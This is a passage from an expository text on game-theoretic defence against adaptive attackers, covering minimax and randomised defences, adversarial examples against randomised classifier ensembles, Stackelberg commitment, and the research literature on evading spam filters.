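If the attacker can observe the odds, the share of attacks on A depends on q, and the defender's loss becomes the larger of 10 − 9q and 1 + 5q. As q increases from 0 to 1, this loss falls from 10 to 4.21, then rises to 6. Randomising helps because the attacker can respond. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) likewise prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that, with no attacker or against an attack fixed in advance, the best randomised classifier has no lower expected loss than deterministic classifiers can achieve.

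Randomising helps only if the attacker cannot see which route the defender actually covers. An attacker who can see it will always use the other route, so the expected loss is 6q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 4q. This is smallest when q is 1, so the defender does best by always covering A, which limits the loss to 6. Covering A with probability 9/14 would raise the average loss to 7.43.

Keeping the choice hidden is hard when the attacker can try more than once. If the defender chooses one route to cover each morning and keeps it all day, an attacker can test both routes and find the uncovered one. Making a new choice for every message avoids this, but an attacker can then keep resending the same attack on A. The chance that A is covered ten times in a row is (9/14)^10, or about 1.2 percent. If failed attempts do the attacker little harm, the defender will probably lose 10. If A were always covered,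 the attacker could get through only on B, for a loss of 6.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that defenders should avoid randomness where possible when attackers have full access to the system. They find that making a defence deterministic simplifies testing and does not weaken a defence that works. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a way to remove the randomness from classifiers that add random noise to each input. The defender draws several samples of noise in advance and classifies every input by a majority vote over those same samples. The resulting classifier performs as well as the original. This is possible because the defender can run every version of the classifier on the same input. The defender in the two-route example has no such option, because there is only one unit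 of protection.

### Randomised classifiers

In the literature on adversarial examples, randomising often means keeping several classifiers and choosing one at random for each input. If the classifiers have different weaknesses, an attacker has to guess which one will be used.

In an example from Meunier and colleagues, half of all inputs lie at 0 on a line and belong to class −1. The other half belong to class +1, with a quarter of all inputs at −1 and a quarter at 1. Of two classifiers, one assigns class +1 only to inputs below −1/2, and the other only to inputs above 1/2. Without an attacker, each misclassifies a quarter of the inputs.

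Suppose an attacker can move every input by up to 1. Each classifier then misclassifies every input, because the attacker can move the outer inputs to 0 and the inputs at 0 to the side that the classifier labels +1. If the defender chooses between the classifiers with a fair coin toss for each input, the attacker still succeeds with all the outer inputs. But the attacker can move an input at 0 in only one direction, and each direction fools only one classifier. The expected error falls from 1 to 3/4, and the error without an attacker stays at 1/4.

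Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, had already proved that such an improvement is always possible in their model. They start with any deterministic classifier, find the best attack on it, and then find the classifier that does best against that attack. With suitable odds, choosing randomly between the two classifiers gives a strictly lower worst-case loss than using the first one alone. They also prove that the game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises, because whenever the defender trains a classifier against the current best attack, a different attack becomes better.

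Their attacker knows how likely the defender is to use each classifier, does not randomise, and incurs a penalty for attacking. In one version, a successful attack is worth 1 and the penalty is a fixed amount λ, between 0 and 1, for each altered input. The proof requires the defender to use the first classifier with a probability greater than both λ and 1 − λ. An attack that fools only the second classifier then succeeds with a probability below λ, so its expected gain is smaller than the penalty. The defender can therefore add a second classifier without worrying much about that classifier's own weaknesses.

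Meunier and colleagues drop the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. There are infinitely many possible classifiers and alterations, so von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply directly, but they prove the same equality for bounded losses under mild technical conditions. The lowest loss that a randomising defender can guarantee, or get arbitrarily close to, equals the highest loss that an attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier. They note that randomising doesn't help when the classes are far enough apart, because some deterministic classifier is already optimal. They leave open exactly when randomising is necessary.

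The first experiments looked promising. Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Under an attack that took account of the odds of each network being used, the mixture classified 55 percent of images correctly, compared with 42 percent for a single network with adversarial training. On unaltered images, the mixture scored 80 percent and the single network 83 percent. Meunier and colleagues later trained mixtures by a different method and improved on adversarial training by only a little more than 1 percentage point. Training two networks this way took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

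The larger gain disappeared under a better attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) trained mixtures by the method of Pinot and colleagues. The usual attack, which tries to increase the average loss of the networks in the mixture, left one mixture with an accuracy of 61.1 percent. Their own attack, designed for mixtures, reduced this to 40.7 percent. A single adversarially trained network of the same type scored 45.7 percent under a standard attack, so randomising had made the defence worse. They found the same pattern with five network designs and four image datasets.

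The usual attack failed because it looks for an alteration that increases the two networks' average loss. Such an alteration may fool neither network, even when others would fool one and so succeed half the time. A similar mistake had occurred before with a defence that resized and padded each image at random. Its designers dismissed an attack over a larger range of random changes as "computationally impossible", but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports an attack that took the whole range into account and got round the defence.

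Classifiers also differ from the routes in the two-route example because one altered image may fool several of them at once. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) work out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers helps against an attacker who faces no penalty. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which each classifier fails under attack. Let p be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool each classifier separately but not both with the same alteration. If p is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂, the defender does best to use each classifier half the time at random, and the error under attack is (η₁ + η₂ − p)/2. Otherwise, the defender should use the better classifier alone.

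For example, suppose the classifiers fail on 50 and 54 percent of inputs. If p is 10 percent, choosing between them with a fair coin reduces the error rate to 47 percent. If p is 3 percent, no mixture has an error rate below the better classifier's 50 percent. Mixing two classifiers can at most halve the larger of their error rates. In practice p tends to be small, because an alteration that fools one network often fools another.

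This explains what went wrong with the method of Pinot and colleagues. It trains the second network only to resist attacks on the first, and an attacker can fool the second on essentially every input. The difference between η₁ and η₂ is then very large, and p would have to be larger still. Pinot and colleagues' theorem is correct, but it assumes that the attacker faces penalties that make some attacks not worthwhile, and the attackers in the experiments faced no such penalties.

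Dbouk and Shanbhag also used their condition to design a better training method. It produced mixtures about as robust as a single adversarially trained network or a deterministic ensemble, with a fraction of the computation. Mixtures take little computation to run because only one network processes each input, and this may be a better reason to use them than any advantage from surprise.

### Planning for a range of attack frequencies

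Between relying on one set of frequencies and ignoring frequencies completely, a defender can allow for a range of them. The standard version of this idea comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. The decision maker has a set C of probability distributions and gives each option f the value

J(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P.

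The decision maker then chooses the option with the highest value. In terms of losses, the defender chooses the defence whose largest expected loss over C is smallest. This rule is the same as ordinary expected utility if C contains one distribution, and the same as the minimax rule if C contains every distribution.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on preferences, most of which are familiar from expected utility theory. One that isn't is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either, since the mixture can hedge against not knowing the probabilities. Another is certainty-independence, which means that mixing both options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred. Expected utility theory extends this to mixtures with any third option,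 including an uncertain one, which rules out preferring the mixture as a hedge.

Suppose the defender in the two-route example believes that between 60 and 90 percent of attacks will be on A. If the defender covers A, the expected loss is largest when 60 percent of attacks are on A, at 6 − 5 × 0.6 = 3.0. If the defender covers B, it is largest when 90 percent are on A, at 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1. No mixture of the two has a largest expected loss below 3.0, so the defender always covers A.

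If the range runs from 30 to 90 percent instead, it includes 5/14, the share at which the two routes are equally good to cover. Always covering A now has a worst expected loss of 4.5. Covering A with probability 9/14, the minimax defence, still limits the expected loss to 4.21, and no other defence does better. Lowering the bottom of the range from 60 to 30 percent therefore moves the defender from always covering A to the minimax defence. Widening the range further, even to all possible shares, would not change the defence again. If the whole range lay below 5/14, the defender would always cover B.

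The result therefore depends on the choice of set, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't specify which set to use. A statistical margin of error isn't enough, since it allows for chance variation but not for attackers who move to B because the defender has covered A. If 80 percent of 1,000 logged attacks were on A, a conventional 95 percent interval runs from about 77.5 to 82.5 percent. To allow for attackers who move, the defender has to consider how low A's share of attacks could fall under the new defence.

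*Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives a way to see how much a choice depends on caution. It calls choosing one option over another objectively rational if the option's expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if its minimum expected utility over the set is at least as high. With a range of 60 to 90 percent, choosing to cover A is objectively rational because it is better than covering B at every share in the range. With a range of 30 to 90 percent, it is not objectively rational to choose either route over the other, so a colleague with the same evidence could reasonably disagree with the minimax choice.

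Brown and Cox also recommend Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Suppose the defender in Brown and Cox's two-target case doesn't know whether the attacker can investigate neither target, only B, or both. Their figures give the following expected deaths.

| | Attacker investigates neither | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

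Protecting A heavily is worse than either of these in every column. Under the rule, the defender protects both targets lightly, which limits expected deaths to 144,000. This choice doubles the expected deaths if the attacker can't investigate at all, but avoids the much larger number if the attacker can investigate both targets.

### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

A common objection to the minimax rule is that real opponents are not perfectly rational. Wang (2011) argues in *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis* that a player who guards against the worst conceivable case may miss better outcomes that a human opponent's likely choices would allow. Wang adds that minimax solutions can be hard to compute and often require unrealistic assumptions about what each side knows.

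The last point is a weaker objection to minimax as a guarantee than as a prediction. In this example, a defender who covers A with probability 9/14 has an expected loss of 4.21 whatever the attacker does. The defender therefore needs no theory of the attacker, but also gains nothing from the attacker's mistakes. If attackers kept to the pattern in last year's log, with 80 percent of attacks on A, always covering A would give an expected loss of only 2.0.

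How much this matters depends on how many attackers respond to the defence. Let α be the share of attacks that come from attackers who observe the defence and choose the most damaging route, and let the rest follow the pattern in the log. If the defender always covers A, the attackers who respond will attack B and cause a loss of 6, while the rest cause an average loss of 2. The expected loss is 6α + 2(1 − α) = 2 + 4α. The minimax defence has an expected loss of 4.21 against either group, so it is better only if α is above about 0.55.

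Covering A with a probability q between 9/14 and 1 is never better than both q = 9/14 and q = 1, because the expected loss changes with q at a constant rate of 11.2α − 6.2 over this range. Raising q reduces the expected loss if α is below about 0.55 and increases it if α is above that.

Tests of classifiers are cautious in another way, because they usually measure accuracy under attack as if every input were an attack. In experiments by Pinot and colleagues, an undefended network classified 88 percent of ordinary images correctly and none of the attacked ones. With adversarial training, the figures were 83 and 42 percent. If all errors are equally bad, adversarial training reduces the total harm only when more than about 11 percent of inputs are attacks. If an error on an attacked image does ten times as much harm, the threshold is about 1.2 percent. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*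 (2021) derives a threshold of this form with a further term for costs. A defender who expects few attacks, each fairly harmless, may be right to leave a classifier undefended.

To use these thresholds, the defender must estimate the quantities to compare with them, and α is particularly hard to estimate. The choice between always covering A and the minimax defence requires only the average of the defender's estimates of α, because the expected loss rises linearly with α. But the defender still needs a basis for that average. Wang quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson's argument that predicting intelligent opponents is circular, because their choices depend on what they expect the player to do, which is what the player is trying to decide. Wang proposes modelling how far ahead opponents actually think, which could produce an estimate of α. Without such a model, the defender has to estimate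 α mainly from the logs.

The defender can learn little about α from logs recorded under the minimax defence. If the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, both routes are equally attractive under that defence, so even an attacker who could switch has no reason to. If the defender then concludes that few attackers respond and starts covering A all the time, a successful attack on B becomes worth 6 to the attacker, while an attack on A is worth only 1, which gives attackers who had never studied the defence a reason to do so.

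A defender who estimates α at 0.3 and always covers A expects to lose 3.2 per attack, about 1 less than with the minimax defence. If attackers learn that B is open and α rises to 0.8, the expected loss becomes 5.2, about 1 more than with minimax. Whether always covering A does better than minimax over time depends on how long attackers take to notice that B is open and how soon the defender sees that they have noticed.

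## Choosing a defence by predicting the attacker's best reply

A defender using the minimax rule prepares for an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible. Most attackers want something for themselves, and a defender who knows what they want can sometimes do better by predicting which attack they will choose. Under the commitment rule, the defender predicts the attacker's best reply to each defence, then chooses the defence that leads to the smallest loss for the defender.

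To apply the rule to the two-route example, we need the attacker's payoffs. Suppose an attack on A earns the attacker 5 if A is uncovered and 0 if it is covered. An attack on B earns 4 if B is uncovered and 1 if it is covered, but the attacker's tools are built for A, so switching to B reduces the gain from each attack by 2. The attacker's net gain from attacking B is therefore 2 if B is uncovered and −1 if it is covered.

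| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Cover A | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Cover B | 5 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

If the defender covers A with probability q, the attacker expects 5 − 5q from attacking A and 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 from attacking B. Both equal 1.25 at q = 0.75. The attacker prefers A when q is below 0.75 and B when q is above it.

The defender's expected loss is therefore 10 − 9q when q is below 0.75 and 1 + 5q when it is above. As q rises from 0 to 1, the loss falls from 10 to 3.25, jumps to 4.75 when the attacker switches from A to B, and then climbs to 6. The defender does best with q at or just below 0.75, where the loss is about 3.25, compared with 4.21 under the minimax rule. The minimax defence covers A only 64 percent of the time because it also guards against attacks on B. This attacker still prefers A at that level of coverage, so the defender can cover A more often without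 causing a switch to B.

### Ties and small errors

At exactly q = 0.75, the attacker has no reason to prefer either route, but the defender loses 3.25 if the attacker chooses A and 4.75 if the attacker chooses B. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) describes game theorists' two conventions for such ties. The follower breaks ties in the way that is best for the leader in a strong Stackelberg solution and worst for the leader in a weak one.

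Under the strong convention, the defender chooses q = 0.75 and loses 3.25. Under the weak convention, no defence is best, because the loss keeps falling as q rises towards 0.75 but jumps to 4.75 when q reaches it. The loss is 3.34 at q = 0.74 and about 3.26 at q = 0.749, so the defender can stay slightly below the tie and lose only a little more than 3.25, provided the attacker's payoffs are exactly right.

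The defender's estimates of the attacker's costs will seldom be exact. If switching to B costs s instead of 2, the attacker is indifferent at q = (4 + s)/8. For s = 1.9 this is about 0.738, so an attacker facing q = 0.75 earns 1.35 from B and 1.25 from A, and attacks B. The defender then loses 4.75. Overestimating the switching cost by about 5 percent leaves the defender 0.54 worse off than under the minimax rule, instead of 0.96 better off. Lowering q to 0.74 would not have been enough to stop the attacker from choosing B.

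Underestimating the switching cost does much less damage than overestimating it. If switching actually costs 2.2, the attacker stays with A up to q = 0.775, and a defender who stops at 0.75 loses 3.25 when about 3.03 was possible. The defender should therefore set q somewhat below the estimated threshold. At q = 0.70 the loss is 3.7, still about half a unit better than minimax, and the attacker keeps attacking A as long as switching costs more than 1.6. The size of the margin should depend on how uncertain the defender is about the attacker's costs, so choosing it requires a model that assigns probabilities to those costs.

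### A spam filter that anticipates disguises

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out an attacker's best reply to a real kind of classifier and built a new classifier around it. Their players are the operator of a spam filter and a spammer who can alter spam before sending it. With the notation slightly simplified, the operator's expected utility is

U_D = Σ P(x, y) [u_D(c(a(x)), y) − v(x)],

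and the spammer's is

U_A = Σ P(x, y) [u_A(c(a(x)), y) − w(x, a(x))].

Both sums run over messages x and their true classes y, which are spam or honest. P(x, y) is the probability of a message before anyone alters it, a(x) is the version that arrives, which is x itself for honest mail, and c(a(x)) is the label the filter gives it. u_D and u_A are the values of that label to the operator and the spammer. The operator also loses v(x) by measuring the message's features, which is almost nothing for email, and the spammer loses w(x, a(x)) by altering the message.

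The original filter is a naive Bayes classifier. Each word adds to a message's score the logarithm of how many times more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter blocks messages that score above a threshold, which depends on the operator's utilities. In the experiments, the operator gained 1 for each correct label, lost 1 for each spam message let through, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked. With a penalty of 10, blocking a message is worthwhile only if the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000, the odds must exceed 500.5 to 1.

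A spammer whose message scores above the threshold looks for the changes that lower the score enough while reducing the spammer's payoff the least. Suppose a message is 3 points too high, and the spammer can add three words that lower the score by 1.5, 1 and 0.8, each reducing the payoff by 1. The message needs all three words, so the total reduction is 3. The spammer adds them if getting through is worth more than 3, and otherwise sends the message unchanged. Finding the best combination is hard in general when changes reduce the payoff by different amounts, but Dalvi and colleagues get a close approximation quickly by rounding the scores.

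The adversary-aware filter starts from the observation that the spammer's changes affect only one of the probabilities in the calculation, which is how likely a given message is if it is spam. The new value is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all spam messages x for which a(x) = x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would send it unaltered. A message padded with words typical of legitimate mail may have been very rare among the spam in the training data. But if it is the easiest disguise for several common spam messages, the sum includes all their probabilities, so the new filter may block it.

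Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 honest messages from a mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages. Getting a message through gave the spammer a utility of 20. In two tests, the spammer could add words, which reduced that utility by 1 per word in one test and by 0.1 per character in the other. In a third, the spammer could replace words with synonyms, and each replacement reduced the utility by 1. The table gives the number of spam messages that got through when the penalty for blocking an honest message was 10.

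| Spammer's changes | Original filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words, cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter did as well against spam with added words as the original did against unaltered spam. The operator's average utility (at most 1), calculated from the counts, was about 0.93 for the original filter with no attack, 0.66 when the spammer added words, and 0.94 with the new filter against the same attack. Synonym substitution was harder to counter. The new filter blocked only one legitimate message, in the synonym test. On a second collection, in which more than half of the mail was spam, the original filter's average utility fell below zero under attack, while the new filter still caught a large share of the spam.

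These experiments test the filter against exactly the spammer it was designed for. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs and utilities, that the spammer knows the original filter completely and believes it is still in use, and that nobody has tampered with the training data. They acknowledge that full knowledge is unlikely, but think each side could make a rough guess.

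This last assumption is the most serious weakness. If the original filter would block a spam message but the spammer could profitably disguise it, the spammer in the model never sends it unaltered. The new filter therefore gives the unaltered message zero probability of being spam and lets it through. Dalvi and colleagues count this as a benefit, because honest messages that the original filter had wrongly blocked now arrive. But a spammer who knew about the new filter could stop disguising messages. When words cost 1 each, the spammer could profitably disguise all the spam that the original filter had caught, so by the formula all of it would get through unaltered.

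The defender who moved the protection between A and B after every recount made the same mistake of planning only for attacks on the old defence. The commitment rule also accounts for the attacker's reply to the new defence, which the 2004 method leaves out. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) describes the 2004 method as the first two steps in a sequence of best replies.

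In one experiment, Dalvi and colleagues ran repeated rounds in which a spammer fitted a naive Bayes model to the current filter's output and attacked that model. The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but when blocking honest mail carried the highest penalty, neither side settled on a stable strategy. Words that indicated honest mail began to appear in spam, so they stopped being useful evidence and the spammer dropped them. They then indicated honest mail again, and the operator's utility alternated between two values.

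They left the general question of equilibrium open, partly because there are so many possible filters. If each of n words can be present or absent, there are 2^n possible messages and 2^(2^n) ways to label them. With only five words, there are more than 4 billion possible filters.

### Attackers who learn the filter by querying it

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that spammers rarely know a filter perfectly. Their attacker can send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker's ideal message is the one that would sell the most, and every change to it costs some sales. The attacker tries to find a message that gets through at close to the lowest possible cost, without having to reconstruct the whole filter.

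An attacker who can query a linear classifier, such as naive Bayes, can provably find a low-cost attack with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If features vary continuously, the attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as desired. If features are words that are present or absent and all changes cost the same, the attacker can always find a message that costs at most twice the minimum, even though it is computationally intractable in general to work out whether a particular word can ever affect the outcome. A defender may therefore be wrong to rely on the filter being hard to learn, because the attacker can find a good attack without learning most of it.

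Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled, and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. In more than half the runs, the attack changed at most 17 percent more words than the minimum needed, and in the worst run it changed 50 percent more. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median attack on the naive Bayes filter took 25,000 queries and changed 34 words. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, it took 261,000 queries but changed only 23 words. The other filter, a maximum entropy model, was easier to attack. With the common words, the median attack on it took 10,000 queries and changed 12 words.

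These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a change that affected the outcome (16 percent of runs for naive Bayes and 28 percent for maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek think a real attacker could usually get past this by starting from a different pair of messages.

For the commitment rule, the main consequence is that trying to evade the filter reduces the attacker's utility in two ways. The changes make every message less valuable to the spammer, while the queries are made only once for all the messages that use the disguise. If a disguise works for a million messages, 25,000 queries add only 2.5 percent to the number sent. If the operator retrains the filter after 10,000 messages and the disguise stops working, the spammer has sent more test messages than spam. Lowd and Meek leave open how much of what an attacker learns about a filter remains useful after retraining.

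A defender can also easily overestimate the attacker's cost of changing a message. Lowd and Meek's measure adds up the differences between the attacker's ideal message and the one actually sent. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), note that an attacker can often swap one feature for another that serves the same purpose, such as "money" for "cash". When they allowed such swaps in a collection of Enron emails, the cost of attacks was much lower, so more attacks would fit within a fixed budget. Overestimating the attacker's cost was the damaging mistake in the two-route example, and a defender who ignores substitutes will tend to make it.

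Li and Vorobeychik also found that the best number of features for a classifier tends to be higher when attackers are present. Engineers usually drop less informative features to keep a classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training data, but a classifier that looks at only a few words is easier to evade. One remedy they propose is to treat each group of substitutes as a single feature, so that swapping one for another does not change the classifier's output.

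### Choosing a model before the attacker replies

Brückner and Scheffer (2011) applied the commitment rule to the training of a classifier itself. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, the learner is the leader and chooses the model's parameters, and the party that generates the data follows. Li and Vorobeychik's paper of 2018 writes a problem of this kind in a form that is easy to compare with ordinary training. If w stands for the parameters, the defender minimises

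Σ ℓ(x; w) over honest x + Σ ℓ(r(x, w); w) over malicious x,

plus a penalty that keeps the model simple. Here ℓ is the loss on one input, and r(x, w) is the version of x that the attacker sends in reply to the model w. Ordinary training uses x itself in the second sum. The method of Dalvi and colleagues uses the attacker's reply to the old model, so the reply doesn't change as the defender tries out new parameters. Under the commitment rule it does change, and to evaluate any candidate model the defender first has to solve the attacker's problem.

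This is performative risk again, with the malicious data coming from attackers' best replies. It takes a lot of computation because the defender has to work out those replies for each defence considered. According to Li and Vorobeychik, Brückner and Scheffer made the calculation manageable by strongly restricting the loss and the attacker's costs, and by requiring features that can take any value, which rules out features such as whether a word is present.

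Li and Vorobeychik handle present-or-absent features by treating each malicious message in the training data as the ideal message of a separate attacker. Each attacker looks for the version that gets through with the smallest penalty for departing from that ideal, and sends the original if every such version exceeds a penalty limit. To keep the calculation feasible, they group the attackers into 100 clusters and add possible attacks to the problem only as they turn out to matter. Even so, the method could cope with only dozens of features. In tests against attackers who behaved as the model assumed, it did significantly better than both an ordinary classifier and Brückner and Scheffer's approach. They also report that a faster method, based on retraining, held up well under several kinds of wrong assumption about the attacker. That is some reassurance about classifiers, although the two-route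 example shows that this robustness doesn't extend to every game.

### Equilibrium when neither side moves first

If the attacker has to choose without seeing the defence, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. The two-route example has only one. The defender must cover A with probability 0.75, because otherwise the attacker would always choose the same route and the defender would always cover it. The attacker must attack A with probability 5/14, because otherwise the defender would do better by always covering one route.

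The defender's odds are the same as under the commitment rule, but the expected loss is 3.25 × 5/14 + 4.75 × 9/14 = 4.21, which is no better than minimax. The loss is higher than under commitment because the attacker now attacks B most of the time. If the attacker were known to attack only A, the defender would always cover A.

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, studied simultaneous games between a learner and an attacker whose interests need not be directly opposed, and found conditions under which there is exactly one equilibrium. Uniqueness is useful in practice because, if a game has several equilibria, a defender who prepares for one may meet an attacker who is playing another. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, derived versions of two standard classifiers from this theory and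 tested them on spam.

These papers fix the form of the classifier in advance. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, instead let the defender use any classifier, or any random mixture of them, and derive what the best ones look like. In their game, a user of the system is an attacker with probability p and otherwise an ordinary user. An attacker chooses a behaviour v, receives a reward R(v) even if the defender detects it, and pays a cost c_d on detection. The attacker's payoff is

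U_A = R(v) − c_d if the defender detects v, and R(v) otherwise.

The defender's payoff is −U_A minus a penalty for false alarms. The penalty is c_fa times the share of ordinary users the defender flags, multiplied by (1 − p)/p to reflect how common ordinary users are. The game is not zero-sum, because false alarms hurt the defender without helping the attacker.

The defender can do as well as possible with threshold classifiers, which flag every behaviour whose reward to the attacker is at least t. The defender chooses t at random. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the possible rewards in increasing order, then in the middle of the range the threshold r_i has probability

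β_i = (r_i − r_{i−1})/c_d.

These odds make the attacker indifferent between the attacks. Suppose the attacker chooses among rewards of 10, 20 and 30, detection reduces the attacker's payoff by 40, and the defender never flags the smallest attack. The chance of detection must then rise by 10/40, or 25 percentage points, with each step up in reward. The attacker expects 10 from the smallest attack, 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 10 from the next, and 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 from the largest. If the defender always flagged rewards of 20 or more, an attacker could take 10 every time without risk, and the defender would raise false alarms without catching any attacks.

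The attacker imitates ordinary users, but only among the more rewarding behaviours. In the middle of the range, the attacker chooses each behaviour with a probability equal to its probability among ordinary users times (1 − p)c_fa/(p c_d). The defender's gain from flagging attackers then equals the cost of flagging ordinary users. In one numerical example, 20 percent of users are attackers (p = 0.2), a false alarm costs 140 (c_fa) and detection costs 120 (c_d), so the factor is about 4.7.

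Dritsoula and colleagues show that the false-alarm term does not affect the attacker's best replies, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum one. The defender's equilibrium strategy is therefore a minimax strategy, which guarantees a limit on the expected loss. If the harm to the defender differs from the attacker's reward, the equilibria stay the same but the guarantee no longer holds, because defence probabilities that make all attacks equally attractive to the attacker need not make them equally harmful to the defender.

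As Dritsoula and colleagues say, the model fails for spam, since a spammer earns nothing from a message that the filter blocks. It suits malicious apps better, since they can earn money for some time before an app store removes them. The model also assumes that detection costs the attacker the same amount whatever the attack, which would be wrong if fines depended on the size of the fraud.

### Commitment or equilibrium for a deployed model

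A defender who can commit never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, provided the payoffs are correct and the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. This is because the defender could always commit to the equilibrium odds. Every attack used in equilibrium is a best reply to those odds, and at least one of them causes no more than the average loss. In the two-route example that attack is A, which reduces the defender's loss from 4.21 to 3.25. When the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, commitment and Nash equilibrium give the same loss, and both agree with the minimax rule.

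The difference can be large when a visible defence deters attacks. In the table with one defence and one attack, suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.5 against unscreened traffic and 0.1 against screened traffic. The attacker gains 10 from a success and the defender loses 100. Each attempt costs the attacker 2, and screening all traffic costs the defender 8 in spoiled use and running costs. If the defender screens a random 80 percent of traffic, an attempt earns the attacker 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 − 2 = −0.2 on average. An attacker who knows this does not attack, and the defender loses only the 6.4 spent on screening. If both sides choose simultaneously, in equilibrium the defender screens 75 percent of traffic and the attacker attacks 20 percent of the time. The defender's expected loss is then 10, which is more than the 8 lost by visibly screening everything.

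Both advantages depend on the defender keeping to the plan. Once the attacker has settled on A, the defender would like to cover A all the time and reduce the loss to 1. Once the attacker has stayed away, the defender would like to stop screening. An attacker who expects this will ignore the announced odds, which returns both sides to the simultaneous game. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, leaving aside games with accidental ties, this problem doesn't arise when the defender's best commitment is a single action rather than a random mix. That action and the attacker's reply also form a Nash equilibrium, so the defender has no reason to deviate.

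The commitment rule fits better than a Nash equilibrium when attackers can query a deployed model thousands of times before the next release, as in Lowd and Meek's experiments, provided the attacker's costs include the queries. A Nash equilibrium fits better when the attacker gets one attempt, or when the defender changes the model faster than anyone can study it. Many real attackers fall between these cases because companies don't publish full descriptions of their spam filters or fraud checks.

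Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge is the cautious choice when secrecy protects the defender. Dritsoula and colleagues simulated a defender who begins to monitor a second feature of network traffic, and found that much of the benefit disappeared once the attacker knew about the monitoring. But in the screening example the defender is better off when the attacker knows. An attacker who hasn't heard about the screening may attack anyway, and the defender then pays for the screening and suffers the attacks that get through.

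## Choosing a defence with probabilities over attackers

A defender who follows the commitment rule and slightly overestimates the attacker's switching cost can do worse than with the minimax defence. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender puts a probability distribution on that cost instead of using a single estimate.

The method uses expected utility at every step, so it assumes that expected utility is a suitable rule against an opponent who is also thinking. Researchers disputed that assumption in the early 1980s.

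### Expected utility against a rational opponent

When von Neumann and Morgenstern founded game theory, they treated probability as long-run frequency rather than as a personal estimate. Kadane and Larkey (1982; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) challenged this choice in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, which opens with the passage where von Neumann and Morgenstern made it. They asked what follows for games if a probability is a degree of belief instead. A defender can have beliefs about an attacker's first move against a new system, even though that move has no long-run frequency.

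Kadane and Larkey advise a player to form probabilities about what the others will do, using all the available evidence, and then maximise expected utility. Levi (1998) restates this position in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*. No standard of rationality determines how a player should arrive at these probabilities. Whether the opponents are rational, whether they expect the player to be rational, and what they want are all empirical questions. Rational players who follow this advice may not reach a Nash equilibrium. Kadane and Larkey add that, on this view, the difference between zero-sum and other games matters less, while the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more, partly because earlier rounds provide evidence about the opponent.

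Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objected that this throws away information. Game theory's solution concepts define rational action when all players expect each other to be rational. A player who knows that the others are rational should take that into account when assigning probabilities. Even when they are not fully rational, he argued, the theory can help a player form reasonable expectations. Kadane and Larkey replied, Harsanyi published a rejoinder, and Roth returned to the dispute with some empirical results in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1983).

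The two-route example shows that each position is partly right. Suppose switching costs exactly 2, both players know all the payoffs, and the attacker cannot see the defence. An attacker who expects the defender to cover A will attack B, which earns 2 instead of 0. An attacker who expects the defender to cover B will attack A, which earns 5 instead of −1. Both attackers are rational, so knowing that the attacker is rational doesn't rule out either attack. To get the equilibrium odds, the defender must also assume that the players' expectations about each other are correct, and Kadane and Larkey can fairly ask for evidence of that.

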